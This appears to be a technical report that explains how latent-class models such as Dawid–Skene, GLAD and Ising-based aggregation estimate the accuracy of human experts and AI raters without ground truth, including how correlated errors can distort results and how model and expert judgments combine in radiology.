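The starting probabilities add up to 2⅓ cancers among the five patients, so the M-step estimate of prevalence is 47%. The AI flagged scans A, B and C, which account for two of those 2⅓ cancers, so its estimated sensitivity is 86%. Its specificity, estimated the same way, is 62.5%. Radiologist 1 has a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 87.5%, and radiologist 2 has 57% and 75%.

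The E-step then updates each scan. On scan C, both radiologists answered no and the AI answered yes. The two products are

cancer: 0.467 × 0.286 × 0.429 × 0.857 = 0.049

healthy: 0.533 × 0.875 × 0.75 × 0.375 = 0.131

so the probability of cancer is 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.131), or 27%. Scans C and D each had one yes vote and started at 33%, but D falls to 13% because its yes came from radiologist 2, whose answers now count for less than the AI's. The next M-step raises the AI's sensitivity to 93% and lowers radiologist 2's to 48%. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. (Five scans are far too few for a real estimate.)

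Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure". However, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, point out that it is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, where small changes no longer increase the likelihood but a very different set of estimates might fit better. They suggest running it from several starting points. They also show how the model weighs votes on a yes-or-no question. Each rater's weight is

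ln(sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)) + ln(specificity / (1 − specificity))

In the opening example, this is about 2.8 for each radiologist and 5.9 for the AI, so the AI narrowly outvotes the two radiologists together.

### Three readers and 1,692 chest X-rays

In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) applied the model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had each recorded whether the lining of the lungs was thickened. All three saw thickening in 34 men, exactly two saw it in 42, and only one saw it in 103.

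The estimated prevalence was 5.4%. The readers' sensitivities were about 76%, 64% and 75%, and their specificities were 99%, 96% and 99%. When Walter and Irwig instead treated the majority's verdict as the truth, the sensitivities rose to 86%, 75% and 84%. This makes the readers look better because it counts a man as healthy when two of them missed his thickening.

The model also separates cases that a majority vote treats alike. By these estimates, a man flagged only by the first reader has about a 27% chance of having thickened lungs, compared with about 6% for a man flagged only by the second, because the second reader raised more false alarms.

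The sensitivities have margins of error of 22 to 34 points because only about 90 of the men had the condition, and X-rays of healthy men provide almost no information about how often a reader misses disease. Walter and Irwig also caution that the second reader may look worse only because the other two tended to make the same mistakes.

### How many raters the data must include

Three yes-or-no raters can give eight combinations of answers. The shares of the eight must add up to 100%, so seven of them are free to vary. The prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities also make seven unknowns. According to Walter and Irwig, three is the smallest number of raters that allows one to estimate all the unknowns without further assumptions, regardless of the number of possible labels.

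Two raters give only three free proportions, which is too few to estimate five unknowns. If an AI and a single radiologist agree on 77% of scans, we can't tell which is better. They would agree that often if the AI were 95% accurate and the radiologist 80%, or if the AI were 80% accurate and the radiologist 95%. More scans would measure the 77% more precisely but still wouldn't show which is better.

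Without a reference standard, researchers often assume that one rater's error rates are known, but Walter and Irwig warn that treating a fallible test as perfect makes the other test's error rates look too high.

The same limit applies to AI raters. For *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) had two language models sort about 35,000 comments in computer code, and combined their labels with the Dawid–Skene model. One of the sorting tasks had six categories. Two raters then give 35 free proportions for 65 unknowns, so their labels alone can't show which language model is more accurate. Other evidence has to fix the error rates, such as comments that people have labelled. (The researchers had labelled 500 by hand.)

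Three raters aren't always enough either. If one of them guesses at random, only the other two provide useful data. The guesser's skill is zero, so the calculation for the AI's skill in the opening example becomes zero divided by zero. A rater who is close to guessing causes almost as much trouble, because small chance variations in the agreement rates produce large changes in the estimates.

The number of unknowns also grows quickly with the number of categories. Each rater has two unknown error rates on a yes-or-no question, 12 on a four-point scale and 20 on a five-point scale. In Dawid and Skene's data, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which meant 63 unknowns. Walter and Irwig expect estimates from such data to be unstable unless the sample is very large. Someone who only needs to know whether patients should have treatment can reduce this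 problem by merging the grades into two.

### Two raters in two populations

A second group of patients can make up for a missing third rater. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two tests are enough if two populations with different disease prevalences receive both. Each population gives three free proportions, so there are six in total, the same as the number of unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences).

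Suppose a radiologist and an AI both read scans from a screening programme, where 10% of patients have cancer, and from a specialist clinic, where 50% do. The radiologist is right 80% of the time and the AI 95%, whether or not the patient has cancer. The radiologist flags 26% of the screening patients and 50% of the clinic patients, a rise of 24 percentage points. The AI flags 14% and 50%, a rise of 36 percentage points.

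The rise in each rater's flagging rate equals the difference in prevalence multiplied by the rater's skill (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The analyst doesn't know the difference in prevalence, but it is the same for both raters. The AI's skill must therefore be 1.5 times the radiologist's, because its flagging rate rose 1.5 times as much. How often the two flag the same patients supplies the remaining information needed to estimate their accuracy. If cancer were equally common in both places, neither rate would rise and the second population would add no information.

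The method assumes that each rater has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. This is doubtful here because patients at a specialist clinic may have larger tumours that are easier to see. Splitting one group of patients by age may not solve the problem, since Walter and Irwig note that breast tissue changes with age, which may affect mammography's accuracy.

### Why most raters must be better than chance

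Every solution has a mirror image that fits the data equally well, as with the agreement rate of two raters. In the mirror image of the opening example, the AI is right 5% of the time and each radiologist 20%. In that of the asbestos workers, about 95% had thickened lungs and the readers were nearly always wrong.

The analyst has to rule this out because no amount of data can. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, require each test's sensitivity to be at least 1 minus its specificity, meaning that a sick person is at least as likely to test positive as a healthy one. A test can be highly accurate and still meet this requirement only with equality. For example, a reader who cleared every asbestos worker would be right about 95% of the time but would have a skill of zero.

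A gentler approach is to start EM from the majority's answers, which usually leads it to the sensible solution if most raters are better than chance. One bad rater then does little harm. If a rater is right only 35% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the model can estimate this from the other raters' answers and count that rater's yes as evidence for no. But if most raters are wrong more often than right, starting from the majority leads to the mirror solution, in which the accurate minority appears incompetent.

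### Allow some items to be harder than others

The Dawid–Skene model gives a radiologist the same chance of missing a large, obvious tumour as a faint one. GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds a difficulty for each item. (The name stands for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties.) For a yes-or-no question, it sets

P(rater j is right about item i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αⱼβᵢ))

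Here αⱼ is the rater's ability, which is zero for a guesser and negative for someone worse than chance. βᵢ is always positive and is smaller for harder items. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an easy item (β = 2) and 60% on a hard one (β = 0.2). A rater with an ability of 1 is right 88% and 55% of the time. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers a rater's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one.

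GLAD adds an unknown difficulty for every item, and three votes give little information about it. In its basic form, GLAD also gives each rater a single ability instead of a separate sensitivity and specificity, so it can't distinguish a rater who misses cancers from one who raises false alarms.

GLAD's formula gives a rater with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right on even the hardest item, so it can't represent an uncommon tumour that most good radiologists mistake for scar tissue.

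### Train a classifier and rate the raters together

Raykar and colleagues use the content of each item as well as its labels. The Dawid–Skene model starts from the same prevalence for every scan, but their model uses a classifier to predict each scan's probability of cancer from measurements such as a lump's shape. The E-step combines this prediction with the raters' votes, and the M-step retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities. The model gives less weight to raters who often disagree with both the other raters and the classifier's predictions.

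Researchers tested a joint method, which estimates the labels and trains the classifier together, on 2,115 regions of mammograms with biopsy results. They simulated five radiologists, two fairly accurate and three little better than guessing. They used AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the estimated labels separated cancers from healthy tissue. The joint method scored 0.991 and majority vote 0.962. With one good radiologist and seven poor ones, the joint method scored 0.967 and majority vote 0.872. In another test, the labels scored 0.921 when they were estimated before the classifier was trained, compared with 0.972 when both were done together.

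The gain in label quality was much smaller with real radiologists. Four of them rated 75 breast lesions on MRI scans, and the estimated labels scored 0.944 with the joint method and 0.937 with majority vote. The sample is small, but real radiologists may also differ less in skill than the simulated ones, and the simulated errors were independent by design.

Raykar and colleagues also suggest using the estimated probabilities to score a classifier that wasn't used to estimate them. This can badly underestimate an AI that is better than the raters. Suppose three radiologists are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and cancer is present in half the scans. When two of them answer cancer and one doesn't, the estimated probability of cancer is 80%, so an AI that correctly answers cancer gets only 80% of the credit. Across all scans, an AI that is right 95% of the time would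 appear to be right about 80% of the time. Including the AI as a fourth rater avoids this if its errors are independent of the radiologists' errors, which is a strong assumption for an AI trained on their labels.

### How much the model improves on majority vote

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared the Dawid–Skene model with majority vote in a simulation with 1,500 yes-or-no items. Of the 12 simulated raters, five were experts (85% to 97% accurate), five were mediocre (58% to 72%) and two were "adversarial" (35% to 50%). Three, five or seven of them voted on each item. The table shows the share of true labels that each method recovered, averaged over 60 runs.

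| Raters | Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including two adversarial raters | 3 | 0.812 | 0.882 | 7.0 |
| | 7 | 0.910 | 0.970 | 6.0 |
| Mediocre raters in their place | 3 | 0.854 | 0.887 | 3.3 |
| | 7 | 0.942 | 0.972 | 3.0 |

With three votes per item, replacing the adversarial raters raised majority vote's accuracy by 4.2 points but the Dawid–Skene model's by only 0.5. The model gained little because it had already learned to ignore or reverse those raters' votes. Its remaining advantage came from giving experts more weight than mediocre raters. If all the raters had been equally accurate, weighting their votes differently would not have helped.

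The Dawid–Skene model's gain over majority vote was larger when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. In that case, with three votes per item, the model scored 0.881 and majority vote scored 0.794. Majority vote treats a yes and a no as equally strong evidence, whereas the model's confusion matrix allows for raters whose yes is more reliable than their no.

A simpler weighting scheme did no better than majority vote with three votes per item. It raised a rater's weight by a fixed amount after each vote that matched the group's answer and lowered it by the same amount after each vote that didn't. Experts and mediocre raters both agreed with the group more often than not, so both usually reached the maximum weight and counted equally. This is a reason not to use existing records of how often each rater agrees with the group as weights in this way.

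The simulated raters made independent errors, as the Dawid–Skene model assumes, so these gains are probably larger than most real panels would see. The twelve raters also differed far more in accuracy than a panel of qualified specialists usually would. With three specialists of similar skill, majority vote may recover the labels about as well as the model, which would then be useful mainly for estimating how accurate the specialists and the AI are.

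## Detect when a latent-class model is wrong

A latent-class model estimates accuracy from how often raters agree. If two raters agree because they make the same mistakes, a model that assumes independent errors will overestimate their accuracy and underestimate the accuracy of a third rater who disagrees with them. When the first two are AI models and the third is a human expert, the analysis can falsely show that the AI models are more accurate.

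### How shared mistakes make AI look better than an expert

Suppose two AI models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each model is right on 800, and each is as likely to be wrong on a yes as on a no. They make 160 of their 200 mistakes on the same questions, so they agree 92% of the time. An expert is right on 850 questions, and the expert's errors are independent of the models' errors. The expert's agreement rate with each model is therefore

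0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%

The analyst sees only these agreement rates. If all errors were independent, 2 × agreement − 1 would again be the product of two raters' skills, which is 0.84 for the two models and 0.42 for each model with the expert. The calculation for three raters then gives

(each model's skill)² = 0.84 × 0.42 / 0.42 = 0.84

so each model's skill is 0.917 and its estimated accuracy is 96%. The expert's skill is 0.42 / 0.917 = 0.458, for an estimated accuracy of 73%. The true figures are 80% and 85%.

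The error also affects individual answers. On 250 of the questions, both AI models disagree with the expert. The independence model gives the AI answer a probability above 99% each time, but the expert is right on 136 of them.

Much less overlap is enough to reverse the ranking. If the models' errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 40 questions. If they were both wrong on 55, they would agree 71% of the time, and all three raters would appear to be 82% accurate. With any more overlap, both models would appear more accurate than the expert, even though the expert is more accurate than either.

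*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes the same problem in veterinary medicine. A vet might run one antibody test on two kinds of sample, such as blood serum and milk, and also use a more accurate test that detects the pathogen directly. The two antibody results tend to be wrong together, which can make the antibody test look more accurate than it is and the direct test look less accurate. In data on toxoplasmosis in pigs, Schoneberg and colleagues calculated correlations of 0.33 and 0.49 between the errors of two tests. In the AI example, the correlation is 0.75 when there are 160 shared mistakes and 0.09 when there are 55.

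A larger sample won't expose the problem, because with only three raters the independence model fits the data in this example perfectly.

### Where shared mistakes come from

AI models may share training data, designs or prompts. Experts who trained at the same school may have learned the same faulty rule. An AI model trained on those experts' labels may learn the rule too, in which case an outside expert who knows the rule is wrong will appear to be the inaccurate one.

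Difficult cases can also cause correlated errors between raters who have nothing in common. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that severe disease is often easier for every test to detect, so several tests tend to miss the same mild cases. In people without the disease, another infection may trigger false positives on several tests at once.

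Suppose half the scans are easy and half are hard, and three raters are each right on 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Each rater is 79% accurate overall, but the independence model estimates 85%. In this case it overestimates all three equally, so their ranking is still correct.

### AI judges that vote together

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example where assuming the judges are independent reverses the answer. Three AI judges vote on a yes-or-no question. Judges 1 and 3 have similar training data and prompts, and judge 2 behaves differently. When judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes, the probability that the true answer is yes is 3.8%. A calculation that assumes independence gives 96.8%, even when it uses each judge's exact error rates.

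The calculation goes wrong because judges 2 and 3 hardly ever both vote yes. This pattern of votes occurs on about 0.02% of the items whose true answer is yes and 0.48% of those whose true answer is no. Multiplying the judges' separate probabilities gives 7.0% and 0.23% instead.

The example is extreme because two of its three judges are wrong more often than right, and the pattern occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight vote patterns, the paper's probabilities imply that the independence rule is right 84% of the time, compared with 86% for the best possible rule.

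Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnets align. For each true answer y, it sets

P(votes | y) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼ(y) Jⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ Wⱼₖ(y) Jⱼ Jₖ)

Here Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. The term hⱼ describes how readily that judge votes yes, and Wⱼₖ is positive when judges j and k tend to vote yes together. If every W is zero, the judges are independent. If the W terms are the same for both true answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If the W terms differ between the two true answers, whether two judges agree is also evidence about which answer is true.

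The researchers tested this on six AI judges and three tasks. They trained all the methods on the judges' votes alone and used the reference labels only to score the results.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

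The Ising model recovered 7 to 8 points more of the labels than the weighted vote did, after learning from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. These scores don't measure how well the model estimated each judge's accuracy. The reference label for toxicity was a vote of human raters.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that even when every judge is better than chance, the independence rule can still get a fixed share of answers wrong, however many judges vote. In these cases, nearly all the judges sometimes switch to the wrong answer together.

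### Asking the same judge ten times

Developers often ask one AI judge the same question several times and treat the answers as separate votes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much the repeats add. Seven language models decided whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item, under three different prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, N ratings are worth

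N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On a set with equal numbers of matching and non-matching answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Even an unlimited number would have been worth no more than two.

The standard latent-class model assumes that a judge has the same chance of accepting every wrong answer. If that chance is 20% and the judge evaluates one wrong answer ten times, it should usually accept it about twice. Real judges accept some wrong answers nearly every time and reject others nearly every time. Zhang and Martinez compared the standard model's 95% intervals for this false acceptance rate with the rate calculated from human labels. In all 42 settings, the interval missed that rate and the model underestimated the judge's total error rate.

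Their replacement, a beta-binomial model, gives each item its own acceptance rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It adds one unknown, ρ, and generally needs at least five ratings per item to estimate all its unknowns. On the balanced set, its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value 90% of the time. But it can't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one if the judge accepts both ten times out of ten.

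### Treat near-duplicates as one rater

The simplest fix is to count near-duplicate raters as one. Near-duplicates include repeated answers from one model and versions of a model that share a base or training labels. In the opening example, dropping one of the AI models leaves two raters, too few for a latent-class model, so the analyst needs another independent rater.

Suppose a second expert is also 85% accurate and makes errors independently of everyone else. The two experts then agree 74.5% of the time. The calculation with one AI model and the two experts gives the correct accuracies, 80% for the model and 85% for each expert.

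High agreement alone doesn't show that two models are near-duplicates, because two models that are each 96% accurate and make independent errors will agree 92% of the time. The analyst therefore needs to know how the raters were trained and what evidence they see. Choosing models from different companies may help, but they can still have learned from much of the same text.

### Look for agreement that the model can't explain

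With four raters, the data can contradict the independence model. In the example, the labels from the two AI models and one expert gave an estimate of 73% for the expert's accuracy. Two experts with that accuracy and independent errors would agree only 60.5% of the time, far less than the observed 74.5%. Statisticians look for such gaps by calculating the residual correlation for each pair of raters, which is the difference between the observed correlation and the one the fitted model predicts.

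A large residual suggests the model is wrong, but often points to the wrong raters. In a 2024 study, Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four medical tests, two of which were correlated among sick patients. They fitted the independence model to about half a million datasets, covering 504 combinations of accuracy, prevalence, correlation and sample size. The residuals signalled some misfit in 74.3% of the fitted models. They flagged the correlated pair only 12.1% of the time, but the two uncorrelated tests 64.9% of the time.

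This happens because the independence model tends to fit the pair with the highest agreement. In one setting, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and shared mistakes raised the correlated pair's agreement from 82% to 87%. The fitted model predicted 86% for that pair by overestimating how often the two tests detected disease. It then predicted 79% for the uncorrelated pair, whose true agreement was 82%, so the uncorrelated pair had the larger residual and wrongly appeared correlated. The residuals worked better when the uncorrelated tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones.

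Larger samples made the 95% intervals more misleading. With 5,000 patients, the intervals for the sensitivities of the correlated tests contained the true values only about 5% of the time. An analyst who adds a dependence term for the pair with the largest residual will often correct the wrong pair.

### Fit rival explanations

The analyst can instead fit several plausible kinds of dependence and compare the accuracies they imply. The four raters in the example have at least two explanations:

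| | The AI models share mistakes | The experts share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each AI model | 80% | 96% |
| Accuracy of each expert | 85% | 73% |
| Agreement between the models | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement between the experts | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Agreement between a model and an expert | 71% | 71% |

Every combination of the four answers has the same probability under both explanations. No sample of answers, however large, can therefore be evidence for one over the other, even though the AI is better than the experts under only one of them.

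In 2004, the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models for Estimating Diagnostic Error Without a Gold Standard* that, with few tests, models with different dependence structures can fit about equally well and still give different estimates of accuracy. Keddie and colleagues found important differences of this kind when they reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients. They recommend allowing for dependence even when it seems slight, because in their simulations the more general model lost little precision.

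*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) evaluates log-linear models of the dependence between diagnostic tests. These models have a term for each test and each correlated pair of tests, the same mathematical form as the Ising model. The researchers based their simulations on studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis, childhood tuberculosis and melioidosis, and generated the dependence in three different ways.

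When the model specified which tests were correlated, its estimates were generally much less biased than those of the independence model, but it still needed a lot of data. In the tuberculosis simulations with 2,000 patients, it overestimated one test's sensitivity by about 7 percentage points on average, even though the same model had generated the data.

They also tried including a dependence term for every pair of tests, with settings that pull each term towards zero unless the data support it. This did almost as well when tests were correlated only among sick patients and the model allowed dependence only there. When tests were correlated among both sick and healthy patients, the fitting procedure reached a stable answer in only 78% of datasets. With 5,000 patients, that fell to between 43% and 59%.

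Poor fit doesn't always mean wrong estimates either. In the HIV simulations, the independence model fitted the data badly but estimated the tests' accuracy without bias. Comparing rival models is therefore most useful for showing how much the answer depends on the assumed structure. The finding is fairly robust if the AI ranks above the experts under every plausible structure. If the ranking changes, the analyst needs evidence from outside the ratings.

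With only three raters, adding dependence terms leaves more unknowns than the data can determine. Schoneberg and colleagues address this by estimating the dependence terms and the accuracies in turn, holding one set fixed while they estimate the other. Their method needs reasonable starting values, and they found that a Bayesian method was more precise when the assumed dependence was wrong.

### Check some items against the truth

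A few items with known answers can show which raters share mistakes, even when thousands of unlabelled items can't. In the example with four raters, both AI models disagree with both experts on about 13% of items. The experts are right on 87% of these items if the models share mistakes, but on less than 1% if the experts do. Checking ten of these items against an independent reference standard would almost certainly show which explanation is closer to the truth.

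Estimating each rater's accuracy also requires a random sample of items with known answers, and a more precise estimate requires a larger sample. Checking only the questions on which the AI models disagree would miss the 160 that both models got wrong in the opening example.

In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of company disclosures paired with accounting rules. Three leading AI models labelled 20,000 pairs. People labelled the pairs on which the models disagreed, but the dataset uses the models' unanimous answer for the other 11,161, so it still contains any mistake that all three made.

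Their results also suggest that human labels can improve on agreement between models alone. On the disputed pairs, a classifier trained on the human labels outperformed 11 methods that combined the models' answers without those labels. The classifier also used the text, which may explain part of the gain. The human labels were an uncertain standard, since most came from a single junior analyst. On 161 pairs that three analysts labelled, two analysts agreed only 65.8% of the time on average.

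An analyst can include known items in the latent-class model by setting the probability of the true label to 0 or 1 for each one and letting the algorithm estimate it for the other items. Zhang and Martinez prove that with such a labelled subset, their model can identify even a judge that is wrong more often than right, which is impossible with unlabelled data alone. But when a judge accepts right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, the known items improve the estimate of how many answers are right without helping to determine which ones.

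### When the inferred class isn't the fact that matters

A latent-class model sorts cases into the hidden groups that best explain the raters' answers, and the analyst decides what to call those groups. Suppose three dentists read X-rays that show lesions on only 27 of 100 diseased teeth. If each dentist marks about 95% of the teeth with visible lesions and no other teeth, the model will estimate that 27 teeth are diseased and that each dentist's sensitivity is 95%, when their sensitivity for the disease is actually about 26%.

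The same can happen with AI judges, which may agree on how fluent an answer is when the analyst wants to know whether it is correct. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) inferred a hidden quality score from the ratings of five AI judges, giving more weight to the judges that tracked it best. The method did at least as well as every alternative in the comparison, but the rank correlation between its scores and human ratings (1 means the same order) was 0.71 for chat replies, 0.56 for news summaries and 0.43 for translations. Errors in the human ratings may explain some of the shortfall, but the inferred quality clearly wasn't the same as the quality those people rated.

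Known items can reveal this problem only if their labels record the fact that matters. For the dentists, those labels must come from tissue samples or a better scan, not another reading of the same X-rays.

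## Combine a model's answer with a less accurate expert's

An expert who is wrong more often than a model may still catch some of its mistakes. Whether to replace the model's answer with the expert's depends mostly on the model's confidence in that answer and on how much their evidence overlaps.

### How much weight an answer deserves

Suppose yes and no are equally likely before anyone answers, and a rater is right with probability p whichever is true. The rater says yes with probability p when the truth is yes and 1 − p when it is no, so by Bayes' rule a yes multiplies the odds of yes by p / (1 − p). If several raters make independent errors, one multiplies their factors together. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, and each answer then has the weight

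w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A yes adds the rater's weight to the total and a no subtracts it. If the total is above zero, yes is the more likely answer. (These are half the weights that Raykar and colleagues use, which measure the difference between a yes and a no, so the same side wins.)

A model that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and an expert who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. If the model is only 70% sure of an item, its weight for that item is 0.85.

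| Experts who all disagree with the model | Their total weight | Chance the model is right if it was 95% sure | Chance the model is right if it was 70% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 70% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 83% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 54% | 13% |
| 3 | 4.16 | 23% | 4% |

One or two experts therefore shouldn't overturn an answer the model is 95% sure of, but three who agree should. When the model is 70% sure, one expert is enough.

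Adding the weights assumes that errors are independent. Three experts who always reach the same conclusion count as one, with a weight of 1.39, so they shouldn't overturn an answer the model is 95% sure of.

When yes and no aren't equally likely, the total starts at the log-odds of yes instead of zero. If one patient in 100 has cancer, it starts at −4.60. When the model and one expert both flag a patient, the total is still slightly negative, and the chance of cancer is 43%. A model's stated probability often already accounts for how common the disease is, in which case adding the starting value would count it twice.

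### When a worse label still helps

If the model were 95% sure of every answer, a single expert's label would never change any of those answers, but disagreements would still show which ones to check.

But a model is usually more confident in some answers than others. Suppose it is about 98% sure of 900 answers and 70% sure of another 100, and that these percentages are accurate. It gets about 950 right. Replacing the 100 less certain answers with those of the 80% accurate expert raises the total to about 960. The model is more accurate than the expert on the other 900, so the expert's labels wouldn't change those answers. There is little reason to ask for them unless someone will check the disagreements.

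This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. If the model gives 95% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time, its answers will wrongly override the expert's. The expert's 80% accuracy is also an average, and items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If the expert is right only 60% of the time on items where the model is unsure, the expert's weight falls to 0.41 and the model's answer should stand.

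An expert with evidence that the model lacks can also help when the model is confident. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloudy area on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely, but a model given only the image has no information about the cough.

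Testing directly whether the expert's label adds information requires items with a reference standard and expert labels given without sight of the model's answer. If the label adds nothing, then on items where the model is 70% sure, it will be right 70% of the time whether or not the expert agrees. If the expert is 80% accurate and the expert's errors are independent of the model's, the model will be right on 90% of those items when the two agree and 37% when they disagree. Even 100 such items would be enough to detect a gap that large.

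With items at many levels of confidence, an analyst can fit a logistic regression:

log-odds that the truth is yes = a + b × (model's log-odds) + c × (expert's answer)

The expert's answer is 1 for yes and −1 for no. For the expert in the example, c would be about 1.39. It is smaller if the expert and the model tend to make the same mistakes, and zero if the expert's label adds no information. A b below 1 usually means the model is overconfident. You can then use the fitted weights to combine answers on new items without assuming independence.

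### What happens when people see the model's answer

In most workplaces, a person sees the model's answer and makes the final decision without calculating weights. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores so that results from different tasks can be compared. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

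Overall, the combinations beat people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, which is the situation this report is about, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Some of the overall loss may come from comparing the combination with the higher of two measured scores. That score is higher partly by luck, so it makes the standard slightly too high. But the same is true of the experiments in which people outperformed the model, and there the combination still did better than either alone.

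One research team whose work Vaccaro and colleagues describe ran the same design on several tasks, with an AI of the same accuracy.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If every answer from the same source deserved the same weight, the best policy would be to follow the AI on every review and the person on every bird, which would give 73% and 81% accuracy. People judging reviews scored below 73% because they overrode the AI too often when it was right. To reach 90% on the birds, people had to know which individual answers were unreliable. If the errors were independent, at least one of the person and the AI was right on about 95% of the birds, so people chose the correct answer nearly every time one was available.

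Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That fits the two tasks, though it remains a hypothesis. If it is true, experts whom a model has overtaken would be least able to tell when to defer to it just when deferring matters most.

The pattern holds for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI on almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person was worth including. In those experiments, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

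AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves and otherwise relied on agreement with a second AI from a different model family. They acknowledge that the two AIs could make similar errors. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task, but this finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

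The averages also have exceptions. At the start of the DeepFact study, an AI agent was much more accurate than specialists working alone. After the specialists reviewed the agent's verdicts, they were more accurate than either had been alone. They could read the evidence behind each verdict, which may have helped them decide when to accept it.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better model

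To find out what goes wrong, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of disease in patients drawn from 324 past cases. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings.

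The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On average, seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy, but seeing the clinical history did. Accuracy here means agreement with five chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. The specialists also had the clinical history, so some of its apparent benefit may come from both groups having read the same notes.

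The radiologists hadn't ignored the AI. Their estimates moved towards its predictions, and they became more accurate when it was very confident and less accurate when it was unsure. A perfect reasoner would never do worse with extra information. To describe the departure from perfect reasoning, Agarwal and colleagues use an equation that is, in simplified form,

log-odds of the radiologist's belief = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own information)

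Someone who combined the two correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI's prediction added to what they already knew. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement (b was less than d). They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

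Ignoring the overlap between the expert's evidence and the model's can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that raises the probability to 30%, and the AI also reports 30% because of the same shadow, so the correct probability is still 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as new evidence counts the shadow twice and arrives at 62%, which is high enough to diagnose a condition the patient probably doesn't have.

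Giving the AI too little weight wastes its advantage, but according to the paper's mathematics, this error alone could not make assistance harmful. It might explain why the radiologists in the study by Lee and colleagues still missed about half of the bowel obstructions after seeing the output of a model that found 82% of them. In the chest X-ray experiment, distrust of AI is probably not the main cause of the error, since only 16% of participants said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

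Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, though many more would if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

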